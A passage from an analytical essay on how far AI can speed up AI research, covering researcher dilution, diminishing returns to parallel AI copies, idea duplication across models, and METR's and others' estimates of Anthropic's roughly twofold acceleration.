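The cutoff falls as the field grows. In a Pareto distribution with k above 1, the average ability of the people above any cutoff is k/(k−1) times the cutoff. The field's total quality is the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability:

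total quality = N · (k/(k−1)) · c = constant · N^(1−1/k)

With k = 2 the exponent is 0.5, so quadrupling the number of researchers doubles their total quality. With k = 4 the exponent is 0.75, and the same increase multiplies total quality by 2.8. An economist with data only on headcount and progress could not distinguish this pattern from that of a field where equally able people get in each other's way.

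The exponent equals the newest recruit's ability divided by the average researcher's, which is a half when k is 2 and three quarters when k is 4. A company that hired the best people first could estimate the exponent by comparing its latest recruits with everyone else.

If researchers also duplicate each other's work, progress depends on total quality raised to the power λ, so the two exponents multiply:

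measured exponent = λ · (1 − 1/k)

If k = 4, a measured exponent of 0.6 implies that λ is 0.8. If k = 2, the same exponent implies that λ is 1.2, which is possible only if extra researchers make each other more productive.

The derivation assumes a fixed population. If the population doubles along with the number of researchers, the cutoff stays the same and total quality doubles. Ekerdt and Wu use this to distinguish dilution, which depends on the share of the workforce that does research, from duplication, which depends on the number of researchers. They call dilution transitional because the share can't rise forever, but duplication can keep getting worse as long as the population grows.

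### How far average ability has fallen

In the United States, the share of workers doing research rose from 0.6 percent in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017, and the total number of researchers grew about sixfold. No survey measures research ability over such a long period, so Ekerdt and Wu used pay to estimate how researchers' ability changed.

If a profession grows by taking in less able people, pay within it should become more unequal, as it did in research. People who move in or out of the profession should also earn less than those who stay in it. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, researchers who were about to leave research earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who were about to move into research earned nearly 20 percent more than those who stayed in other work. People who move between research and other work thus seem to be less able than the average researcher but more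 able than the average graduate outside research.

Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these facts in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. They estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. In an updated version (Ekerdt and Wu 2026), they extended the data to 2021 and put the fall at 53 percent.

Nearly all of the fall comes from the growth of college education. About 10 percent of workers had a degree in 1960 and 37 percent did by 2017, so the typical graduate became less exceptional. The share of graduates who do research dropped from 5.6 to 3.7 percent, which slightly raised the average ability of researchers because graduates who choose research tend to be better at it.

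So actual hiring did not follow the derivation, which assumes that a field hires strictly from the top. The research share of the workforce more than doubled while average ability halved, so by these figures total research ability per worker in the economy rose by less than a fifth. The rise was this small partly because many able graduates who might have become researchers in 1960 now do something else. The Pareto formula would need an exponent of about 0.2 to give the same result, which is far more dilution than k = 2 implies.

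Ekerdt and Wu then recalculate β, the rate at which research gets harder, with λ set to 1. They use a representative productivity growth rate of 1.5 percent a year and assume that the number of researchers grows by 2.6 percent a year. Without dilution, β has to be 1.72 to fit these figures. Subtracting the fall in ability, about 1.2 percent a year, from the growth in researchers lowers β to 0.93. This raises the model's predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 1.08 percent a year instead of 0.58 percent.

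On this accounting, weaker researchers explain just under half of the fall in output per researcher, and harder problems explain the rest. But a sixfold increase over 57 years requires growth of about 3.2 percent a year, not 2.6. At the higher rate, weaker researchers explain closer to 40 percent of the fall, and the factor of 1.85 becomes 1.6.

### Is the fall in ability real?

Other evidence also suggests that the average ability of researchers falls as their number grows. Ekerdt and Wu compared the test scores of two groups of young Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than those in the earlier group, but the scores of everyone else showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially when the country expanded its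 doctoral programmes.

Patents show a similar but less clear pattern. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 42 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that lower ability isn't the only possible reason. The later inventors may have had less experience, or experience may have become less valuable as the amount each inventor has to learn has grown, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

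The size of the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that selection, meaning changes in who goes to college and who does research, caused the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though less so, which suggests that other forces were at work. Ekerdt and Wu reply that those forces could have pushed inequality among graduates either up or down. By their sensitivity figures, if selection caused 10 percent less of the rise than they assume, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15 percent smaller. Their margin of error of a few percentage points covers only chance variation in the survey samples, not an error in this assumption.

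Immigration has a smaller effect on the estimate. If every difference between immigrant and American-born researchers reflected ability, the estimated fall since 1970 would be 32 percent instead of 38 percent. That assumption would require the average immigrant to be 85 percent more able than the average person born in the United States, which Ekerdt and Wu consider extremely implausible.

The direction of the effect seems fairly certain, since a profession is unlikely to grow sixfold without taking in some weaker people. A fall of half is much less certain. Pay is also an imperfect measure of research ability, and it could understate the differences between researchers, since output in Shockley's laboratories varied far more than salaries did.

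### Copies of one good researcher

If an exponent of 0.6 were estimated from human headcounts and k were 4, the exponent for identical AI copies would be 0.8. Using 1,000 times as many copies would then make progress 251 times as fast, rather than 63 times. With Davidson and Houlden's labour share of 0.5, the limit from compute reduces these figures to 16 and 8, so removing dilution would still double the speed-up.

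But it isn't clear that their 0.6 includes any dilution. Davidson and Houlden describe λ as the loss from applying more effort in parallel. If they were thinking only of duplicated work and tasks that people can't divide, raising the value to 0.8 to correct for dilution would be a mistake. That correction applies only to estimates that compare progress with a count of human researchers.

The case for correcting r is stronger, because estimates of r do come from such comparisons. Ekerdt and Wu's figures for the American economy allow a rough test. If we assume, purely for illustration, that λ was 1 and that the number of researchers doubled each time technology did, their uncorrected β of 1.72 gives an r of 0.58 and progress stalls, while the corrected β of 0.93 gives an r of 1.07 and progress accelerates slightly.

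That result depends heavily on its inputs. The corrected r is about 0.75 if the number of researchers grew by 3.2 percent a year, and 0.7 if productivity grew by 1 percent a year instead of 1.5. Applying the full factor of 1.85 to the r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data would still give only about 0.6. Correcting for dilution changes these estimates a lot, but in most of them problems still get harder quickly enough to cause a stall.

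For AI research, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. The field has grown very quickly, which could have lowered the average ability of its researchers. If it hired from the top of a fixed population with k = 4, Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 would rise to 1.6. But AI research has also become better paid and more prestigious, and may have attracted stronger people from fields such as physics and mathematics. If average ability rose by 10 percent each time the field doubled in size, r would fall to about 1.05. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate can't show which way to correct r, because a profession can become less selective while one fast-growing field within it becomes more so.

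Problems may seem to get harder in the human data partly because each new generation of scientists has to spend longer learning what is already known before it can add anything. Copying could also remove this burden of knowledge, since a developer has to train an AI only once and every copy starts with what it learned. The next improvement to a chip would be just as hard to find, but a million copies could start looking for it without being trained separately. How much this would lower β is unknown, and copies with the same training may also be more likely to look in the same places.

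## Whether AI researchers would coordinate better or repeat each other

Human research teams lose effort to hiring, training, misunderstandings and rivalry. Copies of one AI might avoid much of this waste, but they would think alike, so a thousand copies might all try the same few ideas. The parallel exponent, λ, could therefore be higher for AI researchers than for people if they coordinate better, or lower if they repeat each other's work.

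### What copies could share

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) clearly sets out the case that AIs would coordinate better. He argues that people who expect human-level AI tend to focus on how intelligent each system will be and overlook what many of them could do together. He imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management, though he is only 25 percent sure that this picture is roughly right.

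A company with one excellent AI engineer can run a million copies, each with the original's skills, judgment and knowledge of the company's code. The company pays for the training only once, so it can afford to train that engineer far more thoroughly than any human. It can also copy whole teams, and a copied team would start with the advantage that Jaravel and colleagues found among inventors who had worked together for years.

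The copies could then pool what they learn. Patel's central AI would absorb what every copy sees and send out new copies that already know it, whereas a human chief executive has to rely on meetings and summaries. He expects copies to exchange the numbers inside their neural networks instead of sentences, with almost no misunderstanding. In a footnote he concedes that something like language might still be useful, because having to compress a thought can turn raw information into insight.

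Copies might also have little reason to compete. A scientist who wants credit may keep early results secret, and a manager may defend a failing project to protect its budget. In Patel's company, no employee has aims that conflict with the company's. Trammell adds that AI models presumably won't leave to start a competitor, which some growth models treat as a very large benefit. All this depends on how developers train the copies, and rewarding each copy only for its own results could make them compete.

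Some of these savings wouldn't raise λ. If people spend a fifth of their working lives in training, removing it gives a one-time gain of 25 percent in each researcher's productivity, regardless of how many researchers there are. λ rises only if copies avoid waste that gets worse as a group grows, such as running experiments that others have already run. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but he doesn't expect the limit on that number to disappear.

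### Many attempts, few ideas

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If all n attempts are identical, they succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at p. Real attempts fall in between. The table shows two intermediate cases for p = 10 percent.

| Attempts | All independent | Four copies of each idea | At most five ideas | All identical |
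| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 34% | 10% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 41% | 41% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 93% | 41% | 10% |

Trying each idea four times is like having a quarter as many researchers. It slows progress but leaves λ unchanged, because twice as many researchers still try twice as many ideas. A cap on the number of ideas is much worse, because once the group reaches it, extra researchers add nothing and λ is effectively zero.

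An early study found something close to a cap. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 experts to write one idea each for research on language models, and had an AI system generate ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers rated the AI's top-ranked ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, and about equally feasible. (The human ideas were not their authors' best. On average, the experts placed them in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.)

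The AI system had started with 4,000 short ideas per topic. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Only 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. If each distinct idea had a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a breakthrough, 4,000 distinct ideas would have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one, but 200 would have only an 18 percent chance.

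As the number of ideas generated rose from one to 4,000, the number of distinct ideas rose to 200. This corresponds to an average exponent of 0.64, close to the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for λ. But the average is misleading because new ideas were common at first and then became so rare that the number of distinct ideas levelled off, leaving the exponent near zero by the end.

Later work also found repetition across different models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word.

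These numbers exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they look similar even when the ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team measured how often people would have done the same.

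The count of 200 research ideas has a similar weakness. Si and colleagues compared each idea with every earlier one. They used different software to measure similarity, so the error rates don't apply here, but if one comparison in a thousand wrongly flagged a duplicate, and the errors were independent, the 1,001st idea would have a 63 percent chance of failing the test even if it were new. The true number of distinct ideas could easily be well above 200. One person asked for 4,000 ideas on a single topic would surely repeat themselves too, though 4,000 different people might not.

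### Making the same mistakes

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Song and others of leading models from four companies. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' errors was above 0.8, which Song and others attribute to the models having learned from much the same text.

Correlated errors make it less useful for one AI to check another's work. Suppose two models each give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent of questions. If their errors on individual answers have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on 8.2 percent, so the second model catches less than a fifth of the first one's errors. Copies of a single model would probably do worse. But some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for everyone,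 and human experts' errors would be correlated for the same reason.

Castellacci and colleagues also describe Hao and others' analysis of 41.3 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But as AI spread, the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63 percent, and work moved towards areas that had the most data. This is weak evidence about AI researchers, because people chose the topics.

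Developers can make copies less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made models' answers more varied. Trammell thinks AI teams are now much less diverse than human ones, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects further training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

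More variety could remove some of the advantages Patel describes. Copies that have read the same notes understand each other easily, but they are more likely to have the same next idea. If a developer gives them different training and notes, they have more to explain to each other.

### When extra agents helped

An agent is an AI that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They let the single agent work for more rounds to keep the comparison fair.

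They tried four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked independently and the system joined their outputs at the end. The others had a coordinator, discussions between agents, or both. The table shows each change relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Best of the four teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
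| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | +2% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, but the effect varied greatly by task. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about a merger while another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and didn't get far with any of them.

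Planning in Minecraft was different because each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third made the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used effort that could have gone into planning.

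Extra agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, probably because there was less room to improve. This may not apply to difficult research, where even a very good AI would often fail.

The study is only a rough guide to a future AI company. Its newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026, and four agents are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the forecasts. Research also includes both kinds of work. Testing twenty unrelated changes to a training method is more like the financial tasks, and working out why one of them failed is more like the planning.

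Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents, which built eight web applications such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew, and this test didn't measure how good the applications were, so it can't show whether eight is the best size or whether a ninth agent would have been worth the extra tokens.

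Wu and colleagues also designed a team in which specialists worked mostly through a coordinator. The team produced applications of competitive quality using about as many tokens as other systems, but it took longer. Better organisation may therefore reduce some waste but add delays if agents have to wait for the coordinator.

### Longer reasoning or more samples

A developer can spend a fixed amount of compute on one long attempt at a problem or on several shorter ones, called samples, that run in parallel. Suppose each short attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time. If four of them are independent, at least one succeeds 59 percent of the time, so a single attempt four times as long is better only if it succeeds more often than that. If the four short attempts would all be identical, the long one only has to succeed more than 20 percent of the time. The case for letting an AI think longer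 is therefore stronger when its samples are more alike.

Kim and colleagues' independent agents allow a rough comparison between longer work and more samples, since the single agent had more rounds to reason in. The single agent succeeded on 46.6 percent of tasks on average, and the independent agents on 37.0 percent. The single agent did clearly better in planning but clearly worse in financial analysis. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because the system only joined the agents' outputs together and didn't take a vote or pick the best answer.

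Samples are most useful when answers are easy to check. If a computer can verify a proof, one correct attempt in a thousand is enough. Research ideas are much harder to check. In Si and colleagues' study, the best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers' ratings 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1 percent of the time. Even in 2026, Fable 5 scored only 60 percent on Anthropic's TASTE test. If an AI can't tell which of its thousand ideas is good, the company has to find out by running experiments, which also need compute.

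*The Novelty Bottleneck* goes further, arguing that insight comes only from serial thought, so faster thinking helps but more copies don't. That is too strong, because ten copies following different leads are together more likely to reach the insight than a single copy. The argument works better for long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

### One exponent for people and AIs

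Most models of automated research don't allow for AIs coordinating better or worse than people do. Whitfill and Wu add the number of AI copies to the number of human researchers and apply a single λ to their combined research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same λ to interpret the record of human research and to predict what AI researchers will achieve. Davidson and Houlden's main model also has only one λ.

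Giving AI researchers their own exponent is simple. The difficulty exponent, β, describes the problems, so it can stay at the value that fits the human record. The returns to research then change in proportion to λ:

r for AI = r for humans · (λ for AI / λ for humans)

With Davidson and Houlden's medians, r is 1.2 and λ is 0.6. If AI copies coordinated well enough to have a λ of 0.7, r would rise to 1.4. If they repeated each other so much that λ was 0.4, r would fall to 0.8 and progress would stall. Progress stalls when λ is below 0.5, which is only slightly below the human value of 0.6. An error in the human λ largely cancels out of r, because forecasters fit β to it, but a difference between human and AI λ doesn't cancel.

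A separate exponent might still be too generous to very large groups. With any λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress as fast as one likes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a harsher alternative in which each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same fixed amount to the rate of progress, instead of multiplying it. Trammell goes further and proposes a ceiling:

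useful research effort = the smaller of E and P

E is the research effort available, and P is the most effort that existing methods of dividing and combining work can use. Trammell calls these methods "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AIs on one project. Better methods raise P, but finding them also takes research.

If P grows at least as fast as E, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual models hold. If P grows more slowly than E but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less steeply. If P grows only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so historical data are little help in estimating how fast P could grow.

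He suggests measuring λ by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. One candidate problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. If ten times as many agents, with ten times the compute for experiments, made progress four times as fast, λ would be about 0.6. The problem couldn't get much harder during the test, or the result would mix up λ with β. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once.

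## What measured speed-ups at AI companies show

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, and at least one is improving its models faster than before. The faster pace could have come from AI that writes more code, AI that chooses better experiments, or more chips. Each explanation supports a different way of modelling researchers.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from August to October, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

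METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

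METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, close to the 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

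New training methods could be one such factor. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three combined measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration. At about the same time, companies had started using more reinforcement learning and more compute to run each model. Capabilities can therefore advance much faster without any researcher becoming more productive.

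Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimate is still valuable because few outsiders have seen such data, but the public version doesn't break down the acceleration by research stage.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic and METR used overlapping data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

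### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on its training compute as well as its software. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share of it, are uncertain. She then gives labour and compute about equal weight in software research. If compute for experiments stays the same, effective labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

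Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast, which takes 6.25 times as much labour at the start. With a difficulty exponent, β, of 0.25, each doubling of software beyond what the old pace would have brought multiplies the labour needed to maintain the faster pace by 1.41. The requirement rises to 8.8 times as much labour after one extra doubling and 12.5 times after two. Cotra's rough figure for the present is 10 times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

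She pictures this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched that speed-up by hiring, however many people it added. Speed also counts for more than number in the formula that treats the two separately. With a parallel exponent of 0.6, making everyone ten times as fast is worth as much as having 46 times as many people.

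Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how to read numbers like the figure of 10. AI gives a "4x serial labor acceleration" if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. So the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic's AI systems think ten times as fast as its researchers. A researcher with a dozen agents working in parallel could report the same gain as one with a single very fast agent, or one who gets unusually good advice. The measure uses speed as a common unit for all these gains, much as Davidson and Houlden's model uses extra copies.

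Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to her estimate, but this is weak support. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that people find such gains hard to judge. Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, also thought it very unlikely that the true gain had reached 4 times. However, the sceptics' instincts haven't been very reliable either. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

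Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A tenfold gain alone is not enough, because the gain has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most in judging whether the acceleration will compound.

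### What eight times as much code is worth

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to measure from the bottom up how much researchers gain from AI. He started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He then asked how much more research this would allow if AI helped only with coding.

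If researchers used to spend a share b of their time on coding, and code output rises by a factor of M, the simplest version of his model gives:

researcher's speed-up = M^b

With M = 8 and half of all time spent on coding, the speed-up is √8, or 2.83. This Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one. That may be wrong, so Kwa repeated the calculation with other elasticities.

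| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher's speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes. When extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they must code far faster to produce eight times as much code. They gain mainly from the time this frees. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding and need a much smaller speed-up per hour. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding and have sped up at it by a factor of less than 23, which would put the elasticity above 0.5.

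The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses 50 percent because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and he acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. The simple formula gives 1.9 if the share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent.

A line of AI-written code may also be worth less than a line of human code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, researchers become 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive.

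Wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the recent increase, though. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. To explain that rise, the newer models would have to write far wordier code than their immediate predecessors, and Kwa has heard that they don't.

Kwa is also concerned about code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. People at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's statistics for a single check. Such code might be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. Researchers may also write too much code just because coding with AI is fun. After considering all this, Kwa gives a central estimate that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times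 as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Faster researchers still need compute. Greenblatt has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 · (increase in compute)^0.45

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and compute doesn't change, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. That explains how Kwa's estimate for researchers can be above 2 while Anthropic's April estimate for the whole company was well below 2.

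The 1.77 may itself be too high an estimate of overall progress, because Tadepalli uses the same formula for software progress alone. Cotra reasons that software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of capabilities progress. If so, a software speed-up of 1.77 would make capabilities advance only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

Coding alone is also unlikely to account for Cotra's tenfold gain. If researchers originally spent half their time on coding and the elasticity is one, a tenfold gain would require 100 times as much code. With an elasticity of 0.5, even instant coding would make researchers only 4 times as productive. So if Cotra is right about the size of the gain, AI must already help greatly with other parts of the job, such as running experiments and analysing results. Her assumption about compute is the most likely source of any error in her estimate.

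### More chips for experiments

When researchers become more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so their company has a reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this alone reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times as much compute for experiments. Greenblatt's formula then gives:

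speed-up of software = K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K

For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers now have to be only 2.5 times as productive. By the same formula, they would have to be 5.3 times as productive if compute for experiments had stayed on its old path. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents is also 2.5, so the initial speed-up could have come entirely from faster coding and more experiments, with no improvement in research taste. The match is rough because Kwa's figure is for the spring and this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

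The exponents also imply that, on a proportional scale, 55 percent of the gain comes from labour and 45 percent from compute. Splitting the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44 percent for AI's direct help and 36 percent for the extra experiments.

Whether those experiments count as an effect of AI depends partly on definition. Without AI, the company might have had too few ideas ready to test to justify the extra chips, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the gain from those chips as well. But a forecaster who then attributes the whole gain to researchers, and assumes that compute stays fixed, will overestimate how much the next improvement in AI can do without more chips.

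A company can increase its compute for experiments without training its main models on more chips, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how much compute for experiments grew. But Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic could obtain extra compute as easily as extra labour. If it had to take chips away from paying customers, it would probably have increased experiments by less than a factor of K, and AI's direct help would account for more of the speed-up.

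### Engineering and judgment

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", in a passage that Kwa quotes. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold improvement in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold improvement in April 2026.

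The quality of the model also seems to have mattered. Code per person more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, although habits and budgets may have changed too. If the number of copies had been the limit, Anthropic could have run more copies of its older models. An AI that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision, so one person can direct more of its work, even if the AI is no better at choosing what to study.

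Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That share rose so quickly that April's statement is a poor guide to the end of the year. However, an AI could lead many small projects while people still decided which large ones to fund.

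People still seem to make the most important choices. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

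Anthropic's TASTE test provides more direct evidence. Fable 5 scored well below human researchers on it. An AI with that score would be a poor replacement for whoever chooses the company's experiments, though it could help by suggesting options.

On the simplest reading, most of the acceleration so far came from faster and better engineering and the experiments it made possible, while people supplied most of the judgment. In the AI Futures Model, this corresponds to higher experiment throughput rather than better taste. It fits the model's prediction that AI judgment adds little until it is about as good as a typical researcher's. If this reading is right, we can't use the doubling to estimate how much AI with excellent taste would add.

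### Is judgment needed?

Patel thinks AI could transform the field without first acquiring a great scientist's judgment. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, mainly because of recent progress in mathematics. An AI recently took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

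Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and he argues that the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can use it without a theory of why it works.

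He also thinks many improvements come from combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since several had already seen the value of one of its main components. An AI that knows the whole literature and never gets tired might find many such combinations.

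Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who says that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. If so, a lot of labour could make up for mediocre taste. Another researcher reports being limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code.

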